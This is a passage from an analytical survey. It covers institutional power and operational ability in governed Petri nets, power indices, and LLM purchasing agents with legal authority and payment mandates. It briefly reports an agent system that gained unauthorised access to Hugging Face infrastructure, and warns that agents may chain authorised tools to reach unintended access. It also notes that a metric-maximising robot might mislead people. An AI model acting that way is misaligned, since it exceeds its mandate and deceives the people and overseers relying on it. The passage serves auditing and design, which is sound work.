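A governed net detects that the bankrupt broker can sell without authority, but it gives the sale the same institutional effects as an authorised one. In the original consignment, "sell" ends the broker's duty to sell. A sale by the bankrupt broker also ends that duty, so the model records an unauthorised sale as fulfilling it.

The problem is more serious when an act affects other people's powers. Suppose a registry accepts bankruptcy notices from anyone, so a rival can file a false one against the broker. The legitimacy test shows that the rival has the ability to file the notice but not the power. But if the rival files it, the broker loses the power to sell and the creditor gains the power to seize the goods. The false notice then counts as valid in every later configuration of that run.

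In the older account of Artikis and colleagues, the notice would be invalid and would leave the broker's status unchanged. Similarly, in *InstAL* (Padget, Elakehal and colleagues, 2016), an event without institutional power "simply has no effect" on the institutional state, whereas an event without permission produces a violation. In eFLINT, by contrast, an action that breaks a rule "still has its effects", as in governed nets.

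Legal rules sometimes fall between these extremes. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, explains that a defective exercise of a legal power may be void, meaning it has no legal effect, or voidable, meaning a court can cancel its effect. Other people may have relied on that effect before a court cancels it.

A designer who wants acts performed without power to be void could change the update so that the rules for t apply only if the acting agent has the power to perform t. The model would have to record which agent fired each transition. The tokens would move as before, so abilities would still not depend on the policy.

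This change has its own consequences. In the original design, if the bankrupt broker sells the goods, the sale no longer ends the duty, so the broker keeps a duty it cannot fulfil. In the repaired design, a false bankruptcy notice would leave the broker's power to sell intact but still consume the token in "active", so the broker would be unable to sell. Declaring the notice void would not restore that ability, and somebody would also have to switch the till back on.

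For voidable acts, the designer can leave the update as it is and add a transition that lets a court cancel their effects. The rules for this transition have to restore the broker's power and end the creditor's. If the creditor has already seized the goods, the net also needs a way to return them.

### Powers for ordinary acts

The legitimacy test seems too strict for acts that need no institutional power, such as smoking. If a designer added "smoke" to the net, everyone able to smoke would fail the test until the policy gave them the power to do so.

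One reply is that "smoke" should not be in the net, because Marino and colleagues intend their framework for analysing a "normatively relevant process" and lighting a cigarette changes nothing in a consignment. This reply works for smoking, but the net must include some ordinary acts because later acts depend on them. In a warehouse, for example, nobody can load a crate until somebody has packed it. Packing changes no institutional fact, but a net without it would misrepresent when loading is possible.

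It is better to mark each transition as institutional or merely physical, and apply the legitimacy test only to the institutional ones, than to give the packers a nominal power to pack. With the nominal power, the net would pass the test, but the list of powers would no longer show who can change the institution. eFLINT's distinction between physical and institutional actions is a precedent. According to *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language*, physical actions do not themselves raise violations, but they may trigger institutional actions that do.

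If a program generated these labels automatically by treating a transition as institutional only when it triggers a rule, it would overlook acts whose rules are missing, which are the acts the designer needs to check. For example, if somebody forgot to write any rules for "sell", the program would classify selling as merely physical and would not check whether the bankrupt broker had authority to sell.

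The test can also be too lenient, because a position such as pow(B, sell) names only the holder and the act. Sileno and colleagues cite Hart's observation that legal powers usually have three dimensions: who qualifies to hold them, how the holder must exercise them, and which rights and duties the holder can change. Suppose the owner gives the broker the power to sell the goods for at least $500. If the model has a single "sell" transition, a sale for $50 passes the legitimacy test. The designer needs one transition for sales at $500 or more and another for sales below $500, and the broker should have a power only for the first.

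### Powers and duties that depend on other agents

Groundedness has the same weakness as realisability. As Marino and colleagues stress, it does not establish that an agent can ensure the outcome. For example, the broker's power to sell is grounded at the start even if the owner never gives the instruction.

The same limitation is more troubling for duties, because an agent may be sanctioned for failing to fulfil one. After the owner's instruction in the repaired net, the broker can sell, the owner can terminate the arrangement, and the creditor can declare the broker bankrupt. Whichever happens first rules out the other two. If all three were equally likely to happen first, the broker would sell the goods only a third of the time, yet the duty still passes the groundedness test. Marino and colleagues suggest using stochastic Petri nets, which include probabilities and timing, to estimate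 how likely an agent is to exercise a position.

The repaired policy at least ends the duty when the owner or the creditor acts first. A designer who keeps such duties in force should specify that the broker is not at fault if the sale becomes impossible.

The designer can also detect some forms of dependence by checking, for each power or duty, whether its holder could reach the relevant act using only transitions that the holder can fire. The broker fails this check at the start because it needs the owner's instruction. An employee with a power to appeal against a dismissal would also fail if they could appeal only after a clerk opened a case. The employee's power would still pass the ordinary groundedness test as long as the clerk was able to open a case. To address this dependence, the designer could give the clerk a duty to open a case on request, or let the employee open one directly.

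Once the owner has given the instruction, the broker passes this additional check, but the creditor could still act first. The designer needs a logic of strategic ability, such as coalition logic, to rule that out.

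## Including institutional power in measures of agent power

The alignment tests produce a yes-or-no result for each power. An auditor may also want to know how much a process depends on someone who only approves other people's work. The four workflow indices don't measure this because they all start from the agent mapping. A safety officer who performs none of the listed actions scores zero on all four, even if no shipment is valid without the officer's signature.

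The designer can avoid the zero score by modelling the approval as a transition, as the consignment net does with the owner's instruction. The owner and the broker then each score 1/2 on the Shapley–Shubik index for getting the goods sold. But a forger who took the owner's place in the mapping would also score 1/2.

### Influence over future states

Other researchers measure power without a workflow. In robotics and AI, "empowerment" is a measure from information theory of how much causal influence an agent has on the world it can perceive, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) puts it. Formally, it is the capacity of a channel from the agent's actions A to a later state S′:

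𝔈 = max I(A; S′)

I(A; S′) is the mutual information, the number of bits that the later state reveals about the action. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. An agent that can reliably produce any of k distinguishable outcomes has log₂ k bits of empowerment, and an agent whose actions make no difference has none.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They use a Markov decision process, a model in which one agent's actions move the world between states with known probabilities. A goal is a reward function R, which assigns a reward to each state. Their measure averages over many such functions:

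POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*_R(s, γ) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from state s onwards, where γ discounts later rewards. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent gets whatever it does next. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a dead end scores 1/2. A state where the agent can choose between two lasting outcomes scores 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

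Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, designed a metric for AI systems that are supposed to preserve human power. For each goal g that a person might have, they calculate C(g), the discounted probability that the person attains it, given a model of how everyone behaves. The person's power is then

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum covers all possible goals. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so one certain goal counts for more than two coin tosses, and they suggest ζ = 2. Social norms enter only through the model of behaviour. If people generally follow a rule, the probabilities reflect this.

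The safety officer is a simple test case for all three measures. Suppose the officer approves or refuses a shipment, and the crate then either leaves or stays for good. The figures for this example are illustrative and don't come from any of the three papers. For POWER, they assume uniformly distributed rewards. For Heitzig and Potham's metric, they assume an officer who makes no mistakes, two possible goals (the crate leaves or the crate stays) and no discounting.

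| What the staff do | Empowerment | POWER | Heitzig and Potham's metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the officer's decision | 1 bit | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| Follow it nine times out of ten | 0.53 bits | 0.63 | 0.70 bits |
| Ship every crate regardless | 0 bits | 0.50 | 0 bits |

All three measures therefore give an authoriser a positive score, as long as others respond to the authorisation. They measure the practical power that results from acceptance, not the authority itself, so an impostor gets the scores in the top row if the staff always follow the forged approvals, and an officer gets those in the bottom row if the staff always ignore the officer's valid refusals.

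The result also depends on which facts the designer includes in a state. Suppose the staff ship everything, but a state also records whether the shipment was authorised. The officer can now choose between "shipped with authority" and "shipped without authority", so all three scores rise from the bottom row's values to the top row's. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice of facts explicit with a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future state count. A designer can therefore include institutional facts in any of these measures, but must also supply the rules for who can change them, because without those rules an impostor would again score as much as the officer.

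Empowerment is also less suited to measuring powers that an agent uses only once. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) extends the measure to people who react to events as they unfold, but points out that a channel capacity describes what is achievable over repeated uses. Empowerment therefore suits a clerk who approves hundreds of orders better than a board that votes once on a merger.

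Heitzig and Potham's metric does reflect the value of commitments. They prove that, if a perfectly rational person is unsure what a robot will do, a robot that fully maximises the metric never loses, and usually gains, by committing to a suitable policy in advance. The person can then plan better and so attain more goals. But Heitzig and Potham did not investigate people's capability to influence one another's power, as somebody does when appointing a head of department.

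### Indices for compliance and consent

Thomas Ågotnes and colleagues applied the Banzhaf index to norms in *Power in Normative Systems* (2009). Their model consists of states and transitions, a set of norms that rules out some transitions, and an objective, such as "no two forklifts collide". A coalition wins if the system meets the objective when only the coalition's members obey the norms. An agent's score depends on how many losing coalitions would win if the agent joined them.

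Suppose two forklift drivers share a narrow aisle, a rule tells both to give way, and either can prevent a collision by doing so. Each driver's compliance matters only if the other driver disobeys, so each has an absolute Banzhaf score of 1/2. A driver in another aisle scores zero.

This index helps find agents whose disobedience would defeat a rule. It does not measure institutional power, because a site manager who could repeal the rule but never drives a forklift also scores zero. Ågotnes and colleagues found that computing the index is #P-complete in general, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions of a propositional formula.

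Game theorists have included authorisation directly in measures of power. *On authority distributions in organizations* (Hu and Shapley, 2003) gives each member of an organisation a "command game", which lists the coalitions that can determine what the member does. Some coalitions can command the member outright, while others can only approve what the member wants to do. If agent 3 in the warehouse can pack only with the safety officer's approval, neither can get the packing done alone, so each scores 1/2 in agent 3's command game.

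Commands can also pass through other people. In a ten-member example, members 2, 3 and 4 together command members 7 and 8, who then help them command members 3 and 9. Member 3 belongs to the coalition from the start but cannot act freely until 7 and 8 have joined. Hu and Shapley call a coalition winning if its commands eventually reach everybody, and use the Shapley–Shubik index of the resulting game to measure power over the whole organisation. They also recognise that authority needs resources, remarking that a chief executive without secretaries, computers and money is "just a puppet".

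Another approach uses "permission structures", in which a player's work has value only if certain others consent. The name is misleading here, because unapproved work in these models is worthless, not merely forbidden, so the consent is closer to an institutional power. *Incentives to Invite Others to Form Larger Coalitions* (2020) gives the formula

v^P(S) = v(α(S))

where v is the original value of a coalition and α(S) contains the members of S who have all the consent they need from within S. One then calculates the ordinary Shapley value of the new game v^P. Van den Brink (2010), in *Axiomatizations of Banzhaf Permission Values for Games with a Hierarchical Permission Structure*, studies the corresponding Banzhaf values.

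The designer has to decide how far up the hierarchy the need for consent goes. Suppose a director is above a manager, who is above a worker, and the worker does a job worth one unit. If the worker needs the consent of both superiors, each of the three scores 1/3. *Games with a Local Permission Structure* (van den Brink and Dietz, 2014) presents a model in which a player needs permission only from its immediate superiors, who can give it without permission from above. The worker and the manager then score 1/2 each, and the director scores zero. This local model suits a manager with a standing appointment, while requiring the consent of both superiors suits a manager who has to clear every approval with the director.

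These published indices therefore count authorisation, but they do not represent tokens, the order of events, or a worker who goes ahead without consent. Workflow indices represent all three but do not count authorisation.

### Approvals as transitions

Marino and colleagues propose combining the two by interpreting institutional power as "symbolic causation", the creation of symbolic artefacts that affect how agents interact. A signed approval is one such artefact. In a Petri net, signing it can be a transition that puts a token in a place called "approved", just as packing puts a token in "crate packed". They suggest this as a direction for later work and do not define an index for it.

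The governed nets in *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* supply the other ingredient, a record of who has which power at each moment. A designer could combine them by changing the definition of a winning coalition. A coalition S would win if some run of the governed net meets three conditions:

- The run ends in the final marking, including any required approvals.
- A member of S performs every transition in it.
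- Whoever performs an institutional transition has the power to do so at that moment.

The designer can then apply either coalition index as before. The third condition rules out every run with an invalid institutional act, so nobody gains from a false bankruptcy notice.

In the unrepaired consignment, the broker alone can still sell the goods after the instruction and the bankruptcy, and so has an operational score of 1. But no coalition can make a valid sale, so everyone scores zero under the new definition. Calculating the normalised Banzhaf index would then mean dividing by zero, so the software should report that no valid sale is possible.

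### The fork-join workflow with institutional power

The following example is an illustration, not a published result. It adds institutional facts to Skewed, the workflow in which agents 1 and 2 can print a label, only agent 3 can pack, and all three can do the other steps. Suppose the label is now a safety certificate, and agent 2 has no institutional power to issue it but can still print a document that looks the same.

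The Shapley–Shubik scores are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, as before, if any label is accepted. If only a valid certificate counts, every successful team must include both agents 1 and 3. Whichever of them comes second in a random order completes the team, so the scores become 1/2, 0 and 1/2.

Now suppose that agent 4, the safety officer, must also approve each order but takes no part in any other step. A winning coalition needs agents 1, 3 and 4, and the last of them to arrive completes it. Each therefore scores 1/3.

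| What counts as finishing an order | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any label, no approval | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0 |
| A valid certificate, no approval | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A valid certificate and agent 4's approval | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The same, but agent 2 can also issue certificates | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 5/12 |

An auditor should keep both the operational and the valid scores in the top row. Agent 2 has an operational score of 1/6 and a valid score of 0, because it can help get a crate out of the warehouse with a worthless certificate. The reverse is true of agent 4, because if the staff ignore the approval rule, crates can leave without agent 4 but are not authorised to.

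The rows must be compared with care because the scores are shares of a fixed total. Between the first and third rows, agent 3's score falls from 2/3 to 1/3, although its abilities and powers stay the same, and agent 1's score doubles from 1/6 to 1/3. On the absolute Banzhaf index, which does not divide up a fixed total, agent 1 scores 1/4 in both rows, because its gain from being the only certifier is offset by the order now also needing agent 4.

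### Powers to change the rules

The table assumes that the rules stay the same while the agents work. Suppose agent 3 has the power to abolish the approval requirement. If a run can include the abolition, agents 1 and 3 no longer need agent 4, and the scores return to 1/2, 0, 1/2 and 0. If the index covers only the current rules, agent 4 keeps its score of 1/3. Both answers are correct, but for different periods, so an auditor has to state which rule changes the index allows.

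A power to confer powers is easier to include. Suppose there is no general approval requirement, but agent 4 can authorise agent 2 to issue certificates. Agent 3 can then finish an order with either agent 1 or agents 2 and 4 together. Agents 1 to 4 score 1/4, 1/12, 7/12 and 1/12 respectively. Agent 4's score is low because agent 1 can already issue certificates.

Powers to admit new members, create new kinds of act or change the rules retroactively are much harder to include, because they alter the set of players or the record of which past acts were valid, both of which an ordinary power index treats as fixed.

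Some rules also weaken a coalition when somebody joins it. Suppose a panel needs a qualified assessor and two sisters are the only candidates, but a rule against relatives serving together voids any decision they both take part in. Each sister makes the panel valid by joining if the other is absent, and invalid if the other is already on it. These effects cancel out, so each sister scores zero on both indices although the panel cannot work without one of them. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) gives a similar case for the Banzhaf index, in which three players all score zero because their effects cancel out across coalitions.

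### Partial acceptance

An index of valid acts also assumes that everyone accepts the institution's rules. There may be only an 80 per cent chance that the warehouse staff will treat agent 4's approval as necessary. The Shapley–Shubik index of an average of games is the average of their indices, so agent 4 would then score 0.8 × 1/3, or about 0.27, and agents 1 and 3 about 0.37 each.

This is easy to calculate, but as with dismissals, nearly everyone may insist on approval or almost no one may, and the average describes neither case. An auditor would learn more from a set of scores for each case and an estimate of how likely each case is.

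Acceptance can also vary between groups. *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* (2026) assigns each coalition a level of cohesion and uses it to weight the coalition's contribution to a power index. The paper is about parliaments, but a designer could adapt the method by giving more weight to coalitions whose members recognise one another's powers. The designer would need an estimate of cohesion for every coalition.

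Accepted power can also rest on false beliefs. Heitzig and Potham warn that a robot maximising their metric might mislead people about each other's behaviour if accurate beliefs would reduce what they could achieve. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which presents an earlier version of the metric, already mentions this risk. An auditor who finds that staff follow a manager's orders should therefore check what those staff have heard about the manager's authority.

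### Double counting and computing cost

If the warehouse gate opens only after agent 4 approves an order in the software, the approval is both an institutional act and an operational step. Agent 4 then scores 1/3 on an index of valid acts and 5/12 on an operational index. The operational score differs because agent 2's worthless certificate also gets a crate out. Adding the two scores would count the same approval twice. The designer can avoid this by representing the approval once, in a single net, and reporting the scores separately.

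A combined index also takes more computation than an operational one. In both, the number of coalitions doubles with every agent, but the combined index requires searching pairs of markings and institutional states for each coalition. Ten positions that can begin and end independently can multiply the number of states by 1,024. Sampling random orders of arrival reduces the number of coalitions to check but does not shorten each search. Heitzig and Potham's metric avoids coalitions, but they too leave algorithms for large models to later work.

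### Tests for a combined measure

No measure described here handles all of the following cases. They can serve as tests for a new one:

1. **An agent that only approves.** Agent 4 should get a positive score when orders need its approval, whether or not it can do anything else in the warehouse.
2. **An impostor.** Somebody who can issue convincing but invalid certificates should have operational power and no institutional power.
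3. **A withdrawn mandate.** When the broker goes bankrupt, its score for valid sales should fall to zero immediately, even if the goods are still on the shelf.
4. **A valid act in breach of a rule.** A chair who closes a ballot too early should get full credit for closing it, because the act takes effect. The breach belongs in a separate record.
5. **A power that nobody can exercise.** Heitzig and Potham require that adding an unreachable goal leave a person's power unchanged. Similarly, the power to sell goods that no longer exist should add nothing to the broker's score, although the broker's register entry should still show it.
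6. **A long list of options.** In Heitzig and Potham's model, people who choose imperfectly can lose power when they get more options. With ζ = 2 and a moderate error rate (a rationality parameter of 2), the best number is about six. A measure should therefore not simply count an agent's powers.
7. **An approval split into two forms.** If agent 4 has to sign two forms instead of one, its score should stay the same. The coalition indices pass this test, but the usability index does not, because it gives credit for each action.
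8. **A change in acceptance.** If staff stop heeding agent 4, its practical influence should fall while its formal power stays the same, at least until the rule itself loses acceptance.

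## Applying the distinction to agents built on language models

An agent built on a language model combines the model, which generates text, with software that turns some of that text into actions, such as querying a database or sending an email. Some of these agents can now spend money. Suppose a manufacturer uses one to buy workshop supplies. The finance director has authorised it to order from ten approved suppliers, up to €2,000 per order and €10,000 a month.

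### Four lists for one purchasing agent

| List | Entries | Where an auditor can find them |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | The agent can read the stock database, browse the web, log in to suppliers' websites, send email from the purchasing department's address, and charge a company card with a €20,000 limit | Tool settings, stored passwords, network rules, and trials of each act |
| Institutional powers | It can bind the company to an order of up to €2,000 from an approved supplier, within the monthly budget | The finance director's written delegation, and the rules that let the director delegate |
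| Permissions | It may place an order over €500 only after getting two quotes | The purchasing policy |
| Acceptance | Suppliers have to treat its orders as the company's, the bank has to honour the card, the warehouse has to take delivery, and the accounts department has to pay the invoices | Supplier agreements, and records of orders that somebody refused |

If the agent orders €900 of drill bits without a second quote, the order is valid but breaks the purchasing policy. The supplier gets paid, and somebody should look into how the agent skipped a step. But under the company's rules, the agent has no power to place an order for €3,000.

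The list of abilities is the hardest to complete, because some tools are very general. An agent that can send email can accept a supplier's offer by email, which in many legal systems is enough to form a contract. An auditor who looks only for tools with names like "place order" will miss this.

The agent can also buy new abilities. Suppose it pays €40 for a price-comparison service that needs access to the stock database. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) treats a valid payment as logically independent of the decision to activate what the agent bought. The company should therefore decide separately whether to activate the service, even though the purchase was within the agent's budget.

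### A task without access, and access beyond the mandate

Suppose the finance director tells the agent to renew the maintenance contract for the forklifts, but nobody has created an account for it on the maintenance firm's website. The agent has the duty and the power to renew the contract, but not the ability. Marino and colleagues mention a common version of this problem, in which an agent lacks a connection it needs through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking models to tools and data. They expect this to cause poor coordination at best and the failure of a critical task at worst. The groundedness test would reveal the problem before launch. Since the company wants the contract renewed, it has good reason to create the account instead of withdrawing the task.

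The company card has the opposite problem. Its limit is ten times what the agent has the power to spend on one order, so if the agent orders a €15,000 lathe, the payment goes through. An instruction not to exceed €2,000 does not remove this ability, so the company should lower the card's limit. A mismatch can also appear later, for example if the finance director withdraws the agent's authority on Friday but the IT department does not close its accounts until Monday. The agent can then go on ordering all weekend, much like the insolvent broker.

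Marino and colleagues also warn that an agent may combine the effects of its authorised tools to gain access its designers never intended. In July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had gained unauthorised access to part of the AI platform's infrastructure, and OpenAI (2026) then identified the agents as its own models under internal evaluation. An auditor should therefore test what an agent can reach through a series of acts, as well as what each tool does on its own.

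### When an unauthorised act costs the company money

Whether the company has to pay for the lathe depends on the law as well as on its own rules. A human agent can bind a company through actual or apparent authority. Actual authority comes from what the company tells the agent. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) compares it to a specification in computer science, except that the law fills in what the instructions leave out. Implied authority, which is part of actual authority, covers whatever the agent reasonably understands to be necessary for the task. Authority to buy drill bits would probably include authority to pay for their delivery.

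*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that apparent, or ostensible, authority arises when the company's words or conduct represent to somebody else that the agent has authority, and that person reasonably relies on this. The company need not have actually authorised the agent. Suppose the company wrote to its suppliers that "our purchasing assistant now handles all our orders" and didn't mention the €2,000 limit. A human buyer introduced this way could probably bind the company to buying the lathe. In Jones and Sergot's terms, the order would count as the company's in law but not under the company's own rules. The agent could not create this authority by claiming to have it, because the representation must come from the company.

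How this applies to software is less certain. McDermott Will & Emery's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) accepts that a chatbot may not technically be a legal agent, but considers the situation analogous because the question is still whether customers can reasonably treat the chatbot as the company's instrument. The difference matters to the supplier because a human agent who exceeds their authority becomes personally liable, while suing a program would gain the supplier nothing.

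The best-known case about a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt booked flights after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot had advised that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, but according to another page of the website, they could not apply after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal said the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

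The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty of care and carelessly gave misleading information, and Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. The tribunal did not find that the chatbot had authority to grant a discount, yet the damages equalled the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare. Financially, the result was almost the same as if the chatbot had held that power. A company may therefore have to pay for an agent's act even when the agent lacked the power to perform it.

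A German court has since taken a similar approach. A beauty company's chatbot had wrongly described its two managing directors as medical specialists. According to Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in May 2026 that the chatbot's answers counted as the company's own conduct and therefore breached competition law. The court allowed an appeal against its ruling. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar decision in the United States as of June, but noted that a 2025 California law, AB 316, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or foreseeability.

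A Chinese court reached a different result. A user surnamed Liang asked an AI system about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When Liang challenged it, the system promised compensation if its answer was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which Liang did. Sixth Tone reports that the court held that the AI could not make a legally binding expression of intent and that its developer had not authorised it to make one on the company's behalf. Gowling WLG adds that the January 2026 judgment is final because neither side appealed.

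These decisions can be reconciled. Air Canada and the beauty company were responsible for misleading statements on their own websites about their own services. The developer in Hangzhou was not describing its own services, and the promise of compensation was an attempt to create a new debt, which requires a power. None of the three cases involved a purchase order, so they don't settle who pays for the lathe. The company can reduce the risk by telling suppliers about the €2,000 limit before the agent places its first order, because a supplier who knows the limit can hardly claim to have reasonably relied on a larger order.

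### Signed mandates for payments

Suppliers would be even safer if they could check the limit themselves. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to solve the problem that existing payment systems assume a human buyer and cannot validate an agent's authority to make a purchase. Google has contributed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, for further development.

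AP2 uses digitally signed documents called mandates. A Checkout Mandate concerns what the agent buys, and a Payment Mandate concerns how it pays. Each can be open, which means that it sets limits for purchases the agent has yet to choose, or closed, which means that it covers one particular purchase. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, describe how a purchase works when the user is absent:

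1. An employee approves an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate on a screen that no language model controls. Both mandates name the agent's cryptographic key, so no other agent can use them.
2. The employee leaves. The agent puts together an order with the merchant, and the merchant signs it.
3. The agent creates a closed version of each mandate for this order and signs it with its own key. Both contain a digital fingerprint of the merchant's signed order, so neither works for a different order.
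4. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandate. A credential provider, which manages the user's means of payment, checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment credential for this purchase.
5. The merchant's payment processor checks that the credential matches the order and settles the payment. The mandates and receipts can later serve as evidence in a dispute.

The open mandates give the agent a limited power, which it exercises through the closed ones. The agent gets the means to pay only after the merchant and the credential provider accept that exercise of power. This is better than the company card, which lets the agent spend €20,000 before anyone has checked its authority.

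Aviv and colleagues conclude that valid signatures alone do not ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted. A valid signature also does not prove that the user has the power to buy for the company. If a warehouse worker with no purchasing authority signs an open mandate, the signature is genuine, but the agent gains no power under the company's rules because the worker had none to give.

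Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) concentrate on this organisational gap in *Provable Authority*. They are executives at ChainIT, which is developing its own protocol to close the gap, so they have an interest in the diagnosis, but their examples are convincing. A finance director may sign under a delegation that the company has since amended. Two requests may also reach the budget check at the same moment. Suppose the purchasing agent has €1,000 of its monthly budget left and places two orders of €800 each. If each check reads the balance before the other order reduces it, both orders pass and the agent overspends by €600.

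In their design, the company keeps a versioned record of who may act, for what purpose and within what limits. The software checks this record when the payment is due instead of relying on an earlier check. It also reserves the money before issuing a single-use credential for that exact transaction. The agent can work alone within its limits, but a person with independent authority must approve the exact transaction if it involves a new payee or a higher amount. Blackburn and colleagues call the agent "a subject of authority, not a source of it", which fits the chain of powers that begins with the finance director.

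*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that AP2 has no built-in way to recover a payment, so the parties have to rely on arbitration outside the protocol. A company that wants to treat some orders as voidable needs to agree with its suppliers in advance on how to cancel them and refund the payment.

### Experiments on institutions for AI agents

Mandates place an agent's limits in software outside the model. In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) tested whether guarantees of this kind survive when the model changes. They built a simulated mining settlement in which five inhabitants draw water, dig ore and haul loads. A ledger program checks every attempted act against the state of the simulated world and accepts or refuses it. The original inhabitants were conventional programs without a language model.

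Marsden and colleagues chose five properties in advance. The settlement should have a single accepted history. The ledger should refuse every invalid act with a machine-readable reason, and should never accept the same work twice or a false claim that somebody has completed a duty. Inhabitants should also be able to recover their duties from the ledger alone. The experimenters then left the ledger unchanged and interfered with the inhabitants:

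| Change to the inhabitants | Effect on their behaviour | What happened at the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the filter on what they remember | Accepted acts fell from an average of 16.7 per run to 5.7 | Nobody attempted an invalid act |
| Shutting down their programs in the middle of a task | They completed their next accepted act 20 simulated minutes later | It accepted no work twice |
| Replacing them all with a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Accepted acts rose from 16–18 per run to 321–429 in ordinary conditions | It received 2,581 claims of completed duties, none of them false |
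| Giving them a false report about a batch of material that never existed | Those that believed it made roughly 900 useless attempts per run | It refused all 5,455 of the resulting attempts |

All five properties held throughout. The language model also handled refusals better than the original programs. It tried to use resources reserved by another agent between one and three times per run, compared with about 41 times for the original programs.

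The designers wrote the ledger to refuse invalid acts, so one could object that its refusals were to be expected. Marsden and colleagues reply that engineers also design databases to stay consistent, and still need to find out whether they do so under load. This reply is fair for the 5,455 refusals, but not for false claims of completion, because the ledger never received one. Marsden and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe that property as held but not tested under load.

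A more serious limitation here is that the ledger checks acts against the state of the world, not against who performs them. Most of the acts it refused were impossible, such as moving material that didn't exist. Reservations come closer to institutional power, but no inhabitant tried to impersonate another or act under an expired mandate. The experiments also used only one language model, with three runs per condition, and no agent had an incentive to look for a way around the ledger. The manufacturer could run a more relevant test by replacing the model behind its purchasing agent and having the new one attempt orders that are too large, go to unapproved suppliers, or come after the finance director has withdrawn the agent's authority. The manufacturer should test each kind of order both by email and through the suppliers' websites.

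In a separate set of experiments, Marsden and colleagues changed the institution's rules of evidence but kept the same agents. A tribunal had to work out who had sabotaged the mine. When its evidence included the earlier reading that each warning sign had replaced, false accusations fell from 44 to 4 out of 107 verdicts.

Software agents also raise a question that human employees do not, because a company can copy them. If the manufacturer starts a second copy of its purchasing agent, the copy might have its own monthly budget of €10,000 or share the first one's. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, simulated three ways of treating copies. Sixteen providers and sixteen exact copies of their planning software served eight customers, who posted 64 route-planning tasks:

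- In the first institution, each copy is an independent supplier that owns its software, owes the work and receives the payment. The simulation had 40 economic participants.
- In the second, the original provider licenses the copied skill and keeps the right to payment, while a temporary worker without an account does each task. There were 24 participants and 64 temporary workers.
- In the third, each copy is a successor that shares duties with its original. There were again 40 participants.

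The routes, the results of the checks and the completion times were identical in all three arrangements. Only the institutional facts differed, so nobody could tell from the technical record alone who owned a copy or who owed the work. The simulation shows that the three arrangements are coherent, but not which works best. Every task succeeded, so the question of who answers for an unfulfilled shared duty never arose.

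Outside a single company, such institutions may hardly exist. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) examined OpenClaw, an ecosystem of independently run agents that find one another through open registries. It looked for 64 institutional functions derived from the work of the sociologist Talcott Parsons and found public evidence for at most 19 per cent of them (17 to 30 per cent under different assumptions). The agents had plenty of technical infrastructure but almost no active governance. The percentage depends on a contestable theory of what societies need, and the ecosystem may have changed since the spring of 2026. Still, a purchasing agent could deal with strangers there in many ways, although few bodies could decide whether its acts were valid.

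### Whether technical limits are enough

A security engineer might consider most of this bookkeeping unnecessary. If the card declines every payment over €2,000 and the network connects the agent only to approved suppliers, the agent can't exceed those limits, whatever its documented powers. Marino and colleagues' proof that rules alone never remove an ability supports this view, as do the settlement experiments, where the guarantees came from software the inhabitants could not bypass. An agent capable of breaking into another company's systems may still do so when a document denies it the authority.

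The engineer is right about acts that software can check completely. A company whose agent has only a prepaid card and one supplier's catalogue needs little more than a sensible spending limit.

But the engineer took the €2,000 limit from the finance director's delegation. If the director lowers it to €1,000, the card will keep accepting payments of up to €2,000 until somebody compares the two. Nor can anyone tell from a spending limit that the agent has no account with the forklift firm. Email is even harder to control, because the agent can use it both to ask for a quote and to accept one. The company could take email away, but then the agent couldn't do much of its job. Blackburn and colleagues combine both kinds of control by using a record of authority to determine which payments should go through and software outside the model's control to release them.

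Technical limits are also little help once a dispute has begun. If a supplier demands payment for a lathe that the agent ordered by email, the company can confirm from the server's log that the agent sent the message. To decide whether to pay, the company's lawyers will need to see the finance director's delegation and whatever the company told the supplier about it.
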